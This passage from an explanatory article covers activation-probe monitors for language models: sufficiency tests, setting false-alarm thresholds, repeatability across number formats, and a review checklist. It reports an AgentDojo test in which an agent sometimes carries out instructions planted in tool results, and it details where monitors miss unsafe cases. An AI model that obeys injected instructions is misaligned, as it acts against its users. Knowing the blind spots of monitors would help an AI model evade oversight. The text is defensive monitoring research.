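A sufficiency test keeps only a few signals and checks whether the model still performs the task, as Arora and colleagues did with about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a layer's activations into components and gives each one a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The method adjusts the gates to preserve a chosen target while penalising the sum of the gate values. It then replaces the layer's activations with the gated version on new text and compares the model's predictions with the originals.

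The table compares two targets, using medians over seven language models.

| What the gates had to preserve | Total gate weight kept | Change in predictions, relative to the loss | Accuracy lost | Activation variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.37 points | 21.5% |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.80 points | 95.9% |

For a model with 1,024 activations per token, the method uses about 513 components, so 6.6% is the equivalent of about 34 fully open gates. These preserve the next-word predictions quite well while losing almost all of the variance in the activations. Bernas and colleagues explain that later layers are sensitive to errors in some directions and barely affected by errors in others. For small errors, the change in predictions is roughly

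½ × (sensitivity in the directions of the error) × (squared error)

so a large error can be harmless if the sensitivity is low.

A set of signals can pass the test as sufficient for the output and still be useless for predicting the unrecorded activations. A researcher also still has to record the whole vector to calculate the components. Other sets of components might work equally well, and the gated activations may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Bernas and colleagues scored only one predicted word per text, so small errors could still build up over a long answer.

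### Setting an alarm threshold

A monitor has to turn its score into a decision. The usual approach is to choose a maximum false alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold using clean cases held out from training. The number of clean cases limits how low a false alarm rate anyone can certify.

Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on m independent clean cases. If its true false alarm rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

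p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Clean cases, no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% takes at least 59 clean cases, since 58 give a bound just above 5%. With 23 cases, a researcher can't certify a rate below about 12%, however good the probe is. The same bounds apply if the researcher sets the alarm threshold at the highest score among the clean cases. More cases allow a lower threshold. Gao had 100 clean cases for one task, which was enough to use the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

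The cases have to be independent, and each should be the whole unit of work that a false alarm affects. If an agent makes ten attempts at a task and a person has to review the task after any alarm, the task is the unit. With a 5% false alarm rate per attempt, the rate per task is about 40% if the attempts are independent, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 50% depending on how they are related. More attempts at the same few tasks don't add clean cases.

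### What happened in testing

Gao applied these rules to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, made ten attempts at each case, and Gao used the probe to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would carry out the instructions. A false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. Some cases appear in both columns of the results because the agent behaved safely on some attempts and unsafely on others.

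| Budget | Classifier | False alarms, out of 75 cases | Unsafe cases detected, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Text only | 2 (2.7%) | 2 (5.3%) |
| 5% | Activations | 0 (0%) | 2 (5.3%) |
| 10% | Text only | 15 (20.0%) | 22 (57.9%) |
| 10% | Activations | 14 (18.7%) | 20 (52.6%) |

The threshold was set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate in testing was 18.7%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 14 or more false alarms would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used different user tasks, and the threshold apparently didn't transfer from one to the other. This is the same problem as a correlation that weakens on new data, and adding more calibration cases can't fix it if they are unlike the test cases.

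The 5% threshold limited false alarms but missed 36 of the 38 unsafe cases. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts but detected none of the unsafe cases at that threshold.

The probes did better on the tasks with more consistent data. Gao's classifier combining text and activations detected 64% of high-stakes situations and 72% of refusals while staying within a 5% false alarm budget. The web agent had only 23 independent clean cases, so no threshold qualified for either budget and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count this as a false alarm rate of zero.

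These results cover a few models and datasets, and the AgentDojo test had 38 unsafe cases, below its planned minimum of 40. They show that a proxy can have a good AUC and still be a poor alarm, but not how often this happens.

Recording activations added little overhead. Reading one layer of Qwen2.5-7B added no measurable delay when the model processed one text at a time, and 0.067% when it processed eight at once. The recorded activations took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude running the probe and reviewing its alarms.

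### Repeatability

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result, and graphics processors often change that order when the batch size (the number of texts processed together) changes. Rounding also depends on the number format. The common 16-bit format bf16 has three fewer bits of precision than fp16, so its rounding steps are eight times as large.

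In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. He trained each probe at one batch size and number format, then ran it at others and counted how many individual verdicts changed. The table covers every comparison between settings.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text | Average change in accuracy |
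|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Probes on the prompt pass easily, since only about one verdict in 1,300 changed. Verdicts on generated text changed much more often, mainly because the text itself was different. A tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two almost equally likely words, and the model then continues from a different word. In bf16, changing only the batch size caused the two runs to diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In the 32-bit format, it changed no words or verdicts.

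Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they go in both directions. If 14 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and 14 change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 2.8% of the verdicts have changed. Anyone testing a monitor should therefore compare its verdicts example by example. To judge generated text consistently, a developer can save the text and rerun the model over it under fixed settings before applying the probe.

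One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B produces activations too large for fp16 to represent. At three of the four recorded layers, every value was "not a number". A monitor should detect such values and return no verdict.

Khatri tested probes on two easy tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting spam, in batches of at most 16 texts. Probes for harder properties have more examples close to the threshold, so their classifications will probably change more often. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so his results don't show how much the classifications would change if the probes were retrained.

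### A checklist for someone else's probe

- **The claim:** Is it that the signals predict a label, that they predict the other activations, or that the model uses them? Only an intervention can support the last of these.
- **Selection:** Did the researchers choose the neurons, layer and threshold without looking at the test examples?
- **Controls:** How much better is the probe than a good text-only classifier, the same probe on an untrained model, and the same probe on shuffled labels?
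- **Coverage:** Do the training and test examples include the kinds of text on which people will use the probe, and harmless text that resembles the target?
- **Ablation:** Did a new probe fail after the removal, and did removing equally many random directions do less damage?
- **Side effects:** If changing the signal changed the behaviour, what else changed?
- **False alarms:** How many independent clean cases support the stated rate, and does the rate apply to tokens, attempts or whole tasks?
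- **Detection:** What share of real cases does the probe catch at that false alarm rate, and how many of its alarms would be correct if the property were as rare as it is in practice?
- **Repeatability:** How many individual verdicts change when the batch size or number format does?
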